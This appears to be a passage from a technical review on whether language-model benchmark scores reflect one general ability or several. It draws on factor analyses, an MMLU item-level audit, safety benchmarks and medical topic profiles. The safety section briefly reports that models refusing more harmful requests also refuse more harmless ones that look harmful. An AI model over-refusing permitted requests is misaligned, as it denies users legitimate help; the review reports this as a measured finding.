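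Some studies kept more factors. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of mostly reasoning puzzles. Parallel analysis kept five factors, but the largest accounted for 72% of the variance the five explained together. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, and parallel analysis allowed up to three.

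Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, kept eight factors, including long-document comprehension, specialist question answering and graduate-level reasoning, from the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They chose the number with Kaiser's rule and a target of explaining 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule is very lenient here, because it would keep more than a dozen factors even in purely random data of this size. They also required the factors to be uncorrelated, which spreads any general ability across several of them.

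Finding eight factors this way isn't evidence against a strong general factor, but the eight can still be useful for describing models. For example, Maimon and colleagues show two models with clearly different skill profiles but nearly equal ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance explained | Factors kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
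| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% (largest factor) | 3, balancing fit and simplicity |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% (general factor) | 1 by parallel analysis, 2 in the final model |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the explained variance (largest factor) | 5 by parallel analysis |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | at least 85% (all eight) | 8 by Kaiser's rule and the 85% target |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% (only factor) | 1 by parallel analysis |
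| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% (first component) | 1 by parallel analysis |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% (first component) | 1 by parallel analysis |

### How the spread of models changes the number of factors

The size of a general factor depends on which models are in the sample as well as on the tests. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of a general ability and an ability specific to that benchmark, all unrelated to one another. The correlation between two benchmarks is then

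correlation = general variance / (general variance + specific variance)

In a sample that runs from tiny models to the strongest ones, the general ability might have a variance of 4 and each specific ability a variance of 1. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 4/5, or 0.80. Among models of similar strength, the general ability's variance might be only 0.25, while each specific ability's variance is still 1. The same benchmarks then correlate at 0.25/1.25, or 0.20.

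With ten such benchmarks, the first component explains 82% of the variance in the wide sample and 28% in the narrow one. A model that beats another on one benchmark also beats it on a second about 80% of the time in the wide sample, but only 56% of the time in the narrow one.

The apparent number of abilities can change too. Suppose five of the ten benchmarks test recall and five test calculation, and half of each benchmark's specific variance comes from an ability shared by all five in its group.

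| Sample | General variance | Correlation within a group | Correlation between groups | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny to very strong models | 4 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Models of similar strength | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4.4 | 2.4 |

Random data for 100 models would have a second eigenvalue of about 1.4. Parallel analysis would therefore find one factor in the wide sample and two in the narrow one, even though models differ in recall and calculation just as much in both.

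These studies cover a wide range of models. Those in Burnell and colleagues' study had from 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The research group Epoch AI warns that benchmark scores correlate more highly when the models span a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

Several researchers have tried to remove this effect statistically, by subtracting the score that a model's release date or size would predict:

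- In Krakauer's data, removing the trend over time lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%.
- Zhu's first factor explained 74.5% of the variance that three factors explained together, and adjusting for release date lowered this by 14.9 percentage points.
- In Kearns's data, adjusting for model size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

The general factor shrinks after these adjustments but doesn't disappear. The models being compared still differ in strength, because models released in the same month can differ enormously in size, and models of the same size can differ in how well their developers trained them.

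### Is the general factor just model size?

Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a proxy for model size, and proposes a "structured capabilities" model in which size helps determine several capabilities, which in turn determine task scores. The scores follow an S-shaped curve with a guessing floor, like the 3PL, and each task has its own error. In this model, the largest factor's share dropped from 72% to 41%, and the next two factors had 36% and 14%.

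However, when Kearns fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without model size, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve, not the information about size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The full model predicted strong models' scores on tasks left out of the analysis somewhat better than a PCA-based method did, with an average squared error of 1.16 instead of 1.47, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

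A factor that correlates with model size can still be an ability, because larger models may be better at the tasks. For an item bank, it matters more whether one ability score is enough to describe models of similar size.

### Whether models are becoming more specialized

Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance on five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024. Among seven released between April and September 2024, it explained 77%. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers specializing, after a period when they had all built larger models and trained them on more data.

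Seven models per period are too few to rule out chance. The decline could also come from a narrower spread of general ability, as in the worked example. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left less room for strong models to outscore the others. For models released after September 2024, Krakauer gives a share of 64% on four benchmarks, but from only four models, too few for parallel analysis. In every larger sample, parallel analysis kept one factor.

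Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores, found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and interpreted this as evidence of trade-offs, for example between knowledge and coding. But the subtraction would produce negative correlations even without trade-offs. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the component, so what is left of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that add up to zero and have equal variances have an average correlation of −0.25, and the average in Krakauer's data is −0.24.

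A better way to look for trade-offs is to measure general ability with separate benchmarks. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) does this for 12 benchmarks of physical and spatial understanding. The first component explained only 55% of the variance in those 12 benchmarks, and general ability accounted for about half of the agreement between them. Scores for spatial reasoning in videos and for perception across several images were uncorrelated overall, but they correlated at −0.36 among models of equal general ability.

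### Related models are not independent cases

Factor analysis treats each model as a separate case, just as it treats each person in a human sample. But Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that many leaderboard entries are modified, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Zhu's 96 configurations also include the same model at different levels of reasoning effort.

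Treating near-duplicate models as independent makes parallel analysis too lenient. In random data for 19 tests and 4,395 independent models, the size of Kearns's sample, the largest eigenvalue is about 1.1. With only 100 independent models, it would be about 1.9, so a second factor with an eigenvalue of 1.3 would pass only with the larger sample. Removing near-duplicates helps, but it may not change the main result. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results with 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models.

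A family of related models can also produce its own factor. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI examined what remained in its benchmark data after removing the dominant dimension. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this "Claudiness" as strong coding with weak vision and math, a profile common in Anthropic's Claude models at the time. Coding and math may be separate abilities in language models, or one company may have concentrated on coding. These explanations are hard to tell apart when only a few companies make most of the leading models.

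Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of their models at random to check whether their eight factors were stable, and the factors barely changed. But the 60 models came from 24 families, so random removal would usually leave other models from the same families in the sample. Removing whole families would be a stricter test.

### What totals hide about items

Even if one factor explained all the variation in models' benchmark totals, the items could measure more than one ability. Suppose ten benchmarks each contain half recall and half calculation items. Every total then measures the average of the two abilities, so factor analysis yields one factor even if recall and calculation are unrelated. An adaptive test that drew mostly recall items from these benchmarks could rank the models differently from one that drew mostly calculation items.

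Totals also average out the peculiarities of single items. If two items correlate at r on average, two separate totals of n items each correlate at

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

On the Chinese student exam, the first eigenvalue was 25.3 for 300 items, so the first factor explained about 8% of the variance in items. This implies an average correlation of only about 0.08 between items, yet two totals of 300 such items would correlate at about 0.96. Because totals correlate so much more strongly than items, a first factor that explains 75% of the variance in totals can't be compared with one that explains 8% of the variance in items, and neither percentage alone shows whether one ability is enough.

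The tests that Ilić and Gignac used had a median of 300 items. Before the analysis, they dropped items from some tests because the models' answers to them didn't correlate positively with the rest of the test. This makes a total more reliable, but it also removes some of the items that fit a single ability worst. Those items matter more in an adaptive test, which relies on individual items, than in a long total. Hardy and colleagues analyzed individual answers rather than totals, and found that a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark described the answers better than a general factor alone.

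### What the totals support

The totals support using a single number to rank very different models roughly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so a model's standing on one kind of test predicts its standing on another fairly well. The totals give weaker support for ranking the leading models this way, because those models are close in general ability and may differ mainly in their specific strengths. Ho and colleagues summarize models' capabilities with a single number but say that it can't describe them fully.

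The general factor also covers only the kinds of tests in the analysis. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models an image version of Raven's matrices, a test of abstract pattern reasoning. The models' scores barely correlated with their averages on standard benchmarks (0.09), although with so few models the true correlation could be much higher.

For medicine, the most direct evidence from totals comes from Ilić and Gignac's study, which included 719 health questions on topics such as clinical knowledge and medical genetics. Across a wide range of models, scores on these questions correlated at 0.98 with scores on law, business ethics and philosophy, so medical knowledge was almost indistinguishable from other academic knowledge. But a total for all health questions can't show whether models that are strong in pharmacology are also strong in obstetrics. Testing that requires separate scores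 for each subject.

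## Item-level tests of one ability in general knowledge

A benchmark total can combine several abilities, so researchers also have to look at which models got which items right. The most detailed test of this kind for general knowledge used MMLU, which has four-option questions in 57 subjects. Models' ability in science and mathematics differed slightly but measurably from their ability in other subjects. This difference matters little when models vary widely in strength, but it can determine the order of models that are close together.

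### The MMLU audit

In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analyzed the answers of 1,000 open-weights models to all 14,042 MMLU test items. They divided the items into STEM (3,153) and non-STEM (10,889) using the MMLU designers' existing subject categories, which kept them from choosing a split that happened to suit their hypothesis.

They fitted two versions of the 2PL, one with a single ability per model and one with separate STEM and non-STEM abilities. In the second version, each item depends on only one of the two abilities, and the fit estimates the correlation between them. If MMLU measured one ability, the correlation would be 1. The estimate was 0.965, with negligible probability of a value above 0.99.

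The two-ability version has a thousand extra adjustable parameters, so it would fit the same data better even if there were only one ability. Paquin and Jain therefore hid a random 5% of the answers, about 704,000, and compared how well the two versions predicted them. The two-ability version did better by 243.6 nats (units of log likelihood), which was 8.2 times the standard error. But the gain was only about 0.00035 nats per answer. If the one-ability version typically gave the actual answer a probability of 60%, a gain of that size would raise it to 60.02%.

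They also compared STEM and non-STEM scores without IRT, using tests of equal length. They corrected the correlation for measurement error by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, two scores that each have a reliability of 0.98 and correlate at 0.957 have a corrected correlation of 0.977. Over 200 random splits of the items, the corrected correlation also averaged 0.977 and ranged from 0.974 to 0.980, always below the 1 expected if both scores measured the same ability.

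### Why the difference is real but small

The difference is detectable because MMLU is so long. If there were only one ability, a model's measured STEM and non-STEM abilities would differ only by measurement error. If each item contributes 0.15 units of information on average, the standard error of that difference is only about 0.05.

The real differences are several times larger. If two abilities each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at r, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)), which is 0.26 for r = 0.965. Paquin and Jain's estimated differences for individual models had a standard deviation of 0.19, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.98, close to the split-half result.

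Both figures are smaller than the standard error of 0.316 at which many adaptive tests stop. Whether they matter depends on how far apart the models are in ability. The table shows how often the model with the higher non-STEM ability also has the higher STEM ability, assuming the two abilities are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.965.

| Lead in non-STEM ability | Chance of also leading in STEM ability |
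| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 90% |
| 1 | over 99% |

How much the difference between STEM and non-STEM ability affects an adaptive test's score depends on the test's mix of items. About 78% of MMLU is non-STEM, so the score from a test with only non-STEM items would differ from the ability the whole benchmark measures by about 22% of that difference, typically 0.06. With a standard error of 0.316, the total error would be about 0.32. For a test with only STEM items, it would be about 0.38. A single score is adequate for a rough ranking on general knowledge, even if the test's mix of subjects is uneven, but it is less suitable for choosing between two similar models for scientific work.

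An adaptive test drawn from MMLU would probably cover subjects unevenly. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) calibrated each subject separately, mostly on open models. The average discrimination, excluding the factor of 1.7 in their formula, was about 3.3 for high-school government and politics but only 0.27 for high-school mathematics. Of the 270 mathematics items, 121 had a discrimination of zero. Each subject has its own ability scale, so these values aren't strictly comparable. Still, a test that selects items for high discrimination would probably include very few of the mathematics items.

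### Choosing a top 50

Paquin and Jain also measured how many models would be wrongly chosen for STEM work if someone selected them by overall MMLU score. Of the 50 models with the highest overall scores, 39 were also among the 50 best on STEM items. The other 11, or 22% (95% interval 16% to 28%), displaced models that did better on STEM items. For non-STEM items, the share was only 8%.

Much of the 22% comes from the smaller number of STEM items, which makes the STEM ranking less precise. When Paquin and Jain replaced the STEM items with the same number of items drawn at random from the whole benchmark, 14.4% of the top 50 were still misplaced. When they used random groups of whole subjects instead, the figure was 22.4%. The STEM ranking therefore differs from the overall ranking no more than a ranking based on a random group of subjects does.

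The gap between 14.4% and 22.4% suggests that answers within a subject are related in ways that overall ability doesn't explain. If so, models may have many small strengths and weaknesses in particular subjects, and the boundary between STEM and non-STEM may not be especially important. Paquin and Jain treat the 22% as a practical drawback of relying on the overall score, not as independent evidence of two abilities.

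Noise also causes some of the changes in rank. The sample included seven pairs of duplicate models whose overall scores were within 0.1 percentage points of each other. Their STEM ranks typically differed by 3 places, and in one case by 23.

### Does MMLU test recall or reasoning?

The evidence is weaker for the audit's broader claim that MMLU mainly tests whether models can retrieve facts and tests reasoning much less. Paquin and Jain computed nine features of each question's text, including the length of its chain of logical steps, the rarity of its words and the density of named people, places and things. Together, these features explained less than 4% of the variation in item difficulty.

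Some item features had different effects on difficulty in the two parts of the benchmark. After Paquin and Jain allowed for similarities between items in the same subject, only one difference passed their strictest test. STEM items with a higher density of names were harder, but name density made no difference to the difficulty of the other items. However, two sets of items can be hard for different reasons and still produce the same ranking of models. Paquin and Jain acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out comparing models' abilities on one scale.

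They also asked whether strong models lose more accuracy than weak ones when a STEM question needs more reasoning. A simple analysis found a correlation of −0.77 between a model's ability and its sensitivity to reasoning depth, but guessing can create this pattern, because a weak model that gets about 25% right by chance has little accuracy left to lose. Simulated data with guessing and no real effect gave a stronger correlation, −0.90.

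A small effect remained when the researchers included guessing in the response formula. A one-standard-deviation increase in reasoning depth lowers a model's log odds of a right answer by 0.086 more than it does for a model one unit less able. Ignoring guessing, that extra drop would turn a 50% chance into about 48%.

### The case for one ability from shared training

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, give a reason to expect language models to have one ability even though people have several. Language models all learn mainly by predicting internet text, and later training only modifies the result. They hypothesize that this shared objective dominates performance across benchmarks, but also allow that other abilities may exist and matter much less.

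They say their analysis of a five-subject version of MMLU validates this assumption, but the check is indirect. They developed a statistic for finding faulty items, based on how consistently the answers to each item correlate with the answers to the others. On the MMLU items, the statistic ranked a faulty item as more suspicious than a sound one 86% of the time. They don't report how many factors these items have, or whether several abilities would predict the answers better than one.

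The check shows that most items rise and fall together, but several correlated abilities would also produce that pattern. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, set out the mathematics. They prove that if the total score captures everything the answers reveal about ability, there is only one ability, and no two items can be negatively correlated. The reverse doesn't follow. Under the two-ability formula, the covariance between items j and k has approximately the same sign as

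a1j × a1k + a2j × a2k + r × (a1j × a2k + a2j × a1k)

where r is the correlation between the abilities and each ability has a variance of 1. Suppose r is 0.5 and every item has a discrimination of 1.5 on either recall or calculation. The expression is 2.25 for two recall items and about 1.13 for one item of each kind. Every pair of items is positively correlated, even though the test measures two abilities.

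The MMLU audit contradicts the strict version of the hypothesis but fits the weaker one well. STEM and non-STEM ability correlated at 0.965, so a shared ability could account for 96.5% of the variance in each. Shared training may not explain this correlation, though, because the models ranged from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters, and a wide range of sizes raises correlations by itself.

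### A contrast from safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks are a useful comparison because developers usually wait until after the text-prediction stage to train models to refuse harmful requests, and they don't all do it in the same way. If shared text prediction explains why one ability dominates in knowledge tests, a single ability should explain refusals less well.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 81 language models' responses to 398 items from HarmBench, a set of requests that models should refuse. It compares a statistical model with a single refusal ability to one with separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Log-loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to each held-out response, was 0.322 for the best one-ability model and 0.258 for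 the three-ability model. Lower is better, and this difference means that the typical probability given to the actual response rose from about 72% to 77%.

The abilities for direct and embedded requests correlated at 0.785. The copyright ability correlated less strongly with both, at 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model has memorized. Without the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one, with a log-loss of 0.278 compared with 0.293.

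That last comparison is less certain, because it relied on a one-ability 2PL that seems to have gone wrong in the main analysis, where its log-loss was 0.470, compared with 0.330 for the simpler Rasch model. The 2PL includes the Rasch model as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well, but the published fit statistics imply that it fitted much worse. The evidence against a single ability on the full set of items doesn't depend on the 2PL, because moving from one ability to three also reduced the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263 when both models were Rasch models.

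The study also illustrates how an ignored ability can look like DIF. When the researchers matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on a single ability, 13 items appeared to favor one company's models, but only one did after they matched the models on the three separate abilities.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate one-ability 2PL to each of eight safety benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the eight abilities of 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones that looked harmful, so scores on the two kinds of benchmark were negatively correlated. This method can show how benchmarks relate to one another, but it can't reveal several abilities within a single benchmark such as HarmBench, because it assumes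 each benchmark measures only one.

### What each kind of test can show

Held-out prediction tests whether adding more abilities to the statistical model helps it predict answers that the researchers hid from it. The size of the improvement matters as well as its statistical significance, so the table converts the published results into the average gain in log likelihood per hidden answer.

| Data | Comparison | Gain per answer |
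| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (Paquin and Jain) | two abilities instead of one | 0.0003 |
| HarmBench without copyright items (Stewart and colleagues) | two instead of one | 0.015 |
| Eight safety benchmarks (Fonseca Rivera and colleagues) | two instead of one | 0.022 |
| HarmBench (Stewart and colleagues) | three instead of one | 0.064 |

The gains aren't exactly comparable, because the studies hid different data. Paquin and Jain, and Stewart and colleagues, hid scattered answers, so the statistical model was fitted to each language model's other answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues hid all the answers of some language models, which is a harder test, although near-copies of those models could still be in the training data. Adding abilities can also improve held-out prediction if the one-ability formula has the wrong shape, for example by leaving out guessing.

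Eigenvalue tests are quick to run because they need only the correlations between items, but the share of variance explained by the first factor is hard to interpret. When Takayama and Shimizu simulated a test that measured exactly one ability, the first factor explained only 49% of the variance in right and wrong answers. It explained 100% when they used the exact probabilities of being right instead. In their real data, from about 6,480 open models, the share ranged from 21% for high-school mathematics to 63% for high-school government and politics. These shares are based on the probability that a model gave to the correct option, not on right and wrong answers, so 49% isn't the right benchmark for them. They fall well short of 100%, but this could be due to either additional abilities or quirks of individual items.

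Counting eigenvalues can also be unreliable when there are far fewer models than items. On the 5,055 safety items that varied among the 134 models, parallel analysis allowed up to 22 factors, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard as an overcount. On the same models' abilities on eight benchmarks, it gave two or three factors, depending on the extraction method. In the item-level data, held-out prediction improved substantially up to three abilities and only slightly with a fourth, while the two-ability model had the best Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes complexity. The researchers conclude that there are at least two abilities but don't claim an exact number.

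Confirmatory models test a particular division of the items and estimate how closely the resulting abilities are related, so they are the most useful tests for deciding whether to report separate scores. But they can't detect divisions that nobody thought to test. The correlation of 0.965 between STEM and non-STEM doesn't rule out a much lower correlation between, say, law and chemistry. A division can also predict well without being the right one. On HarmBench, seven abilities based on the type of harm predicted about as well as the three based on the type of request, with a log-loss of 0.255.

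### Open models and frontier systems

The MMLU audit used models from a public leaderboard, which may not represent today's leading systems. Many of the models were closely related, since the 1,000 entries included 869 distinct models but only 50 combinations of base model family and size. If the sample effectively contained only 50 independent models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.965 would run from about 0.94 to 0.98.

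Item properties also changed between generations of models. When Paquin and Jain calibrated the items on two random halves of the sample, the difficulties correlated at 0.992, but each half contained relatives of the models in the other. When they compared 99 early models with 606 more recent ones, from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2, the correlation fell to 0.832. Many items also showed differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that models of equal ability but from different families had different chances of answering correctly. When other families were compared with Llama, 30% of the items showed moderate or large DIF for Yi models, 43% for Mixtral and 45% for Solar. Since many entries in a family are versions of the same base model, some of this DIF may come from the quirks of a few models.

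As with benchmark totals, the correlation would be lower among models of similar strength. If the difference between STEM and non-STEM ability stayed as large as in the audit, but the leading models varied only half as much in general ability, the correlation would be about 0.87. If they varied one-fifth as much, it would be about 0.52.

The leaderboard's testing method could also matter, because it recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer option directly after the question, so the model couldn't work through a calculation first. Many leading models now reason at length before answering, which could make them stronger in mathematics relative to other subjects. In the audit, the models with unusually high STEM ability were mostly ones tuned for reasoning. Qwen2-72B's STEM ability was 0.88 standard deviations above its non-STEM ability, more than four times the typical difference.

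Researchers could repeat the test on closed models, at least on a small scale. Takayama and Shimizu used item-level MMLU answers from 79 models on the HELM leaderboard, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini. With 79 independent models, a correlation of 0.965 would have a 95% interval of about 0.95 to 0.98.

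## Item-level tests of one ability in medical knowledge

Fewer item-level studies cover medical knowledge than general knowledge, and most of them test far fewer models. Published scores suggest that language models rank in nearly the same order on cardiology and biostatistics questions as on the rest of medicine. Their order is quite different on questions about communicating with patients. Much of the other evidence that models are stronger in some areas of medicine than in others is too noisy to rely on.

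### Medical subjects within MMLU

Takayama and Shimizu checked whether one factor was enough within each of several medical subjects in MMLU. They measured misfit with the standardized root mean square residual (SRMR), which is roughly the typical gap between the observed correlation of two items and the correlation that one factor implies. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.08 are acceptable.

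| MMLU subject | First eigenvalue divided by second | SRMR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virology | 8.2 | 0.085 |
| College medicine | 7.1 | 0.094 |
| Clinical knowledge | 6.1 | 0.105 |
| Anatomy | 4.8 | 0.117 |
| Professional medicine | 4.8 | 0.119 |

All five subjects have a dominant factor, but none meets the rule of thumb. They fit one factor worse than high-school psychology (0.070) but much better than abstract algebra (0.188). Takayama and Shimizu regard these checks as exploratory and do not claim that one dimension is adequate in general.

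The figures in the table come from the probabilities that about 6,480 open models gave to the correct options. When the researchers instead used right and wrong answers from 79 models, the eigenvalue ratio for college medicine fell from 7.1 to 2.1 and the SRMR rose from 0.094 to 0.484. Medical knowledge is unlikely to be that much more fragmented in the smaller group. Correlations between items scored right or wrong are very unstable with only 79 models, so a study of that size can hardly test whether the questions in a medical subject measure one ability.

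### Eleven topics, eleven separate scores

The most detailed medical profiles come from *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of about that size. It introduced MedIRT, a test of 1,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from three public benchmarks, with 100 in each of 11 topics from the US medical licensing exam's content outline. A language model sorted the questions into topics, and in a check, a medical expert found about 1% of the labels wrong.

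The 2025 version of MedIRT covered 80 models, and a later version covers 71. In the 2025 version, each model had to reply with a single letter, and the researchers counted any other reply as wrong. They fitted a separate 2PL to each topic using the models' answers, so MedIRT doesn't depend on how difficult the items are for students.

Luo and colleagues chose 11 separate one-ability models because a single multidimensional model gave unstable estimates. They attribute the instability to highly correlated topics and possible dependence between items. The small number of language models must also have contributed, since each item's properties had to be estimated from only 80 answers. The unstable estimates are therefore not evidence for or against a single medical ability.

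Separate statistical models for each topic are easier to fit, but they don't use a language model's cardiology answers to help estimate its knowledge of, say, the kidneys. They also don't estimate how closely the topics are related.

### What the factor screen can show

The later version of MedIRT adds a screen for unidimensionality. Within each topic, Luo and colleagues kept only items that loaded above 0.30 on a single factor. This left 645 of the 1,100 items, with 31 to 69 per topic.

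Such a screen makes a topic look more unidimensional without testing whether it was. Suppose a topic has 70 items that test recall and 30 that test judgment, and each item loads 0.6 on the ability it tests. If the two abilities correlate at 0.2, the recall items load about 0.59 on the main factor and the judgment items about 0.20. The screen removes all the judgment items, and the remaining 70 items fit one ability perfectly but measure only recall.

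The screen can also miss a second ability. If recall and judgment correlate at 0.6, the judgment items load about 0.46 on the main factor, and all 100 items pass. A better test would compare a one-ability model with a two-ability model before removing any items.

Chance also affects which items are kept. With 71 models, the standard error of a correlation of 0.40 is about 0.10, so an item with a true loading of 0.40 would fall below the cutoff about one time in six. The error is probably larger for items scored right or wrong.

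The later version also reports that the share of held-out answers predicted correctly rose from 81.2% to 83.3%. The rise is weak support for the screen if the second figure excludes the removed items, because answers to items that barely relate to ability are hard to predict. For example, if the statistical model correctly predicted 83.3% of answers to the 645 retained items and 78.2% of answers to the other 455, its overall accuracy would be 81.2%, and dropping the 455 items would raise it to 83.3% without improving any prediction.

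Comparing the rankings with outside benchmarks is a more independent check. Rankings from the full and screened item sets agreed almost equally well with those benchmarks, so the screen adds little for anyone who mainly wants to rank models. It may still help find faulty questions. In the 2025 version, 15 difficult items had negative discriminations, meaning stronger models were more likely to miss them. One of these, about rapid prototyping, had "All of the above" as an option and imprecise wrong answers.

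### How much of a topic profile is real

In the 2025 version, Claude 3 Opus had the most striking profile, ranking 23rd overall but first in communication and interpersonal skills. Luo and colleagues describe models' profiles as "spiky" and warn that a model trustworthy in cardiology might be dangerously unreliable in communicating with patients.

Which model ranks first in a topic is much less certain than it appears from the profiles. GPT-5 had the highest score in seven topics according to the published score table (eight according to the abstract). The table below shows the other four topics.

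| Topic | Highest-scoring model | Its score | GPT-5's score | Lead | Standard error of the lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communication | Claude 3 Opus | 1.80 | 1.31 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Multisystem disorders | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.43 | 1.89 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Reproductive and endocrine | Codex Mini | 2.31 | 2.08 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Blood and immune | GPT-OSS-120B | 2.56 | 2.45 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

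None of these leads is much larger than its standard error, so GPT-5 could be the strongest model in all four topics. Picking the top scorer among 80 models also favors those that were lucky. In reproductive and endocrine medicine, GPT-5 answered slightly more questions correctly than Codex Mini but scored lower because it missed items with higher estimated discriminations. Those estimates came from only 80 models.

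The true errors are probably larger than the published ones, because the estimates of a topic's item properties are also uncertain. In their MMLU analysis, Takayama and Shimizu found that the typical error in a model's estimated ability rose from 0.175 to 0.239 when they allowed for uncertainty in the item estimates. They calibrated the items on thousands of models, so the effect could be greater with only 80 models.

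Luo and colleagues report reliabilities between 0.93 and 0.95 for all 11 topics, but the figures don't settle these doubts, because the sample ranged from GPT-5 to very weak models, including two versions of Llama Guard, which Meta built to screen text for harmful content. A topic score can reliably separate GPT-5 from Llama Guard and still be a poor guide to which of two leading models is better.

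One can use the published scores to calculate how reliable three of the topics are among the 25 strongest models and how closely each topic follows the average of the other ten.

| | Cardiovascular | Biostatistics and epidemiology | Communication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability, all 80 models | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Reliability, top 25 models | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Correlation with the other topics, all 80 models | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
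| Correlation with the other topics, top 25 models | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.00 |

In these data, models' scores in cardiology are almost indistinguishable from their scores in the rest of medicine. The correlation between the two across all 80 models is 0.97, and measurement error alone accounts for nearly all of the gap between that and 1. The same is roughly true of biostatistics. Some of this agreement could come from the test's strict format, since a model that often fails to reply with a single letter loses marks in every topic.

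Communication scores, by contrast, are uncorrelated with scores in other topics among the top 25 models. The 95% interval is wide, from about −0.4 to 0.4, because there are so few models, and choosing them by their overall average lowers the correlation slightly. Even so, a correlation as high as cardiology's is very unlikely.

Some individual models' scores also differ between topics by too much to be measurement error. Claude 3 Opus scored 1.80 in communication but averaged 0.38 in the other topics, a gap of about four standard errors. It fairly clearly does better on these communication questions than its overall rank suggests, although it isn't clear that it is the best of the 80 models at them. Inflection 3 Productivity was slightly below average overall but scored 1.19 in communication.

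It is harder to tell what the communication questions measure. Only 109 of the 7,906 questions in the original pool were about communication, so the researchers had to use almost all of them. Only 31 of the 100 they used later passed the factor screen, the fewest of any topic. The models may have a distinct communication ability, or many of the questions may have debatable answers that some developers' models happen to share. The topic still produces unusual profiles in the later version, where Kimi K2 scored 2.04 in communication and GPT-5 only 1.05, but those scores come from just 31 questions.

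These results suggest that an adaptive test of medical knowledge could cover cardiology and biostatistics reasonably well with a single score. It would need a separate score for communication, or at least a fixed quota of communication items.

### Scoring mastery instead of ability

Cognitive diagnosis is a different way to build a profile. It classifies a test-taker as having mastered or not mastered each of several skills, called attributes, instead of placing them on a scale. In their cognitive diagnostic study, Zheng and colleagues applied it to 41 models, as of October 2025, and 2,809 items from the same national question bank as their adaptive trial. The attributes were 22 medical subdomains. The method works as follows:

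1. Experts label each item with the one to three subdomains it tests.
2. For every possible combination of mastered and unmastered subdomains, the computer works out an ideal set of answers. With 22 subdomains there are 2²², or about 4.2 million, combinations. If an item tests one subdomain, the ideal answer is right for a model that has mastered it and wrong for one that hasn't. If it tests several and the model has mastered only some, the ideal answer is a value between 0 and 1, estimated from the models' answers.
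3. The computer assigns each model the combination whose ideal answers are closest to its actual ones. It gives each item a weight of 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p is the share of models that answered it correctly.

This approach doesn't require a large sample or assume that one ability explains the answers. It can also handle an item that requires two kinds of knowledge, such as reading an electrocardiogram (ECG) and choosing a drug.

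Zheng and colleagues report that the models mastered between 17 and 20 of the 22 subdomains. All the models mastered the same 15, including cardiology and endocrinology, but none mastered liver disorders or the subdomain covering ECGs, hypertension and lipids. They conclude that total scores can hide dangerous gaps, and that a hospital should check a model's profile before using the model in a particular department.

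However, "mastery" here can't mean what it would mean in a hospital, because Qwen2.5-0.5B counts as having mastered cardiology even though it got only 31.5% of the bank right in the adaptive trial. The weights may explain this. With 41 models, an item that all but one got right has a weight of about 42. If all the models got an item right or all got it wrong, p(1 − p) is zero, so the researchers substitute 0.0001, which gives a weight of about 10,000.

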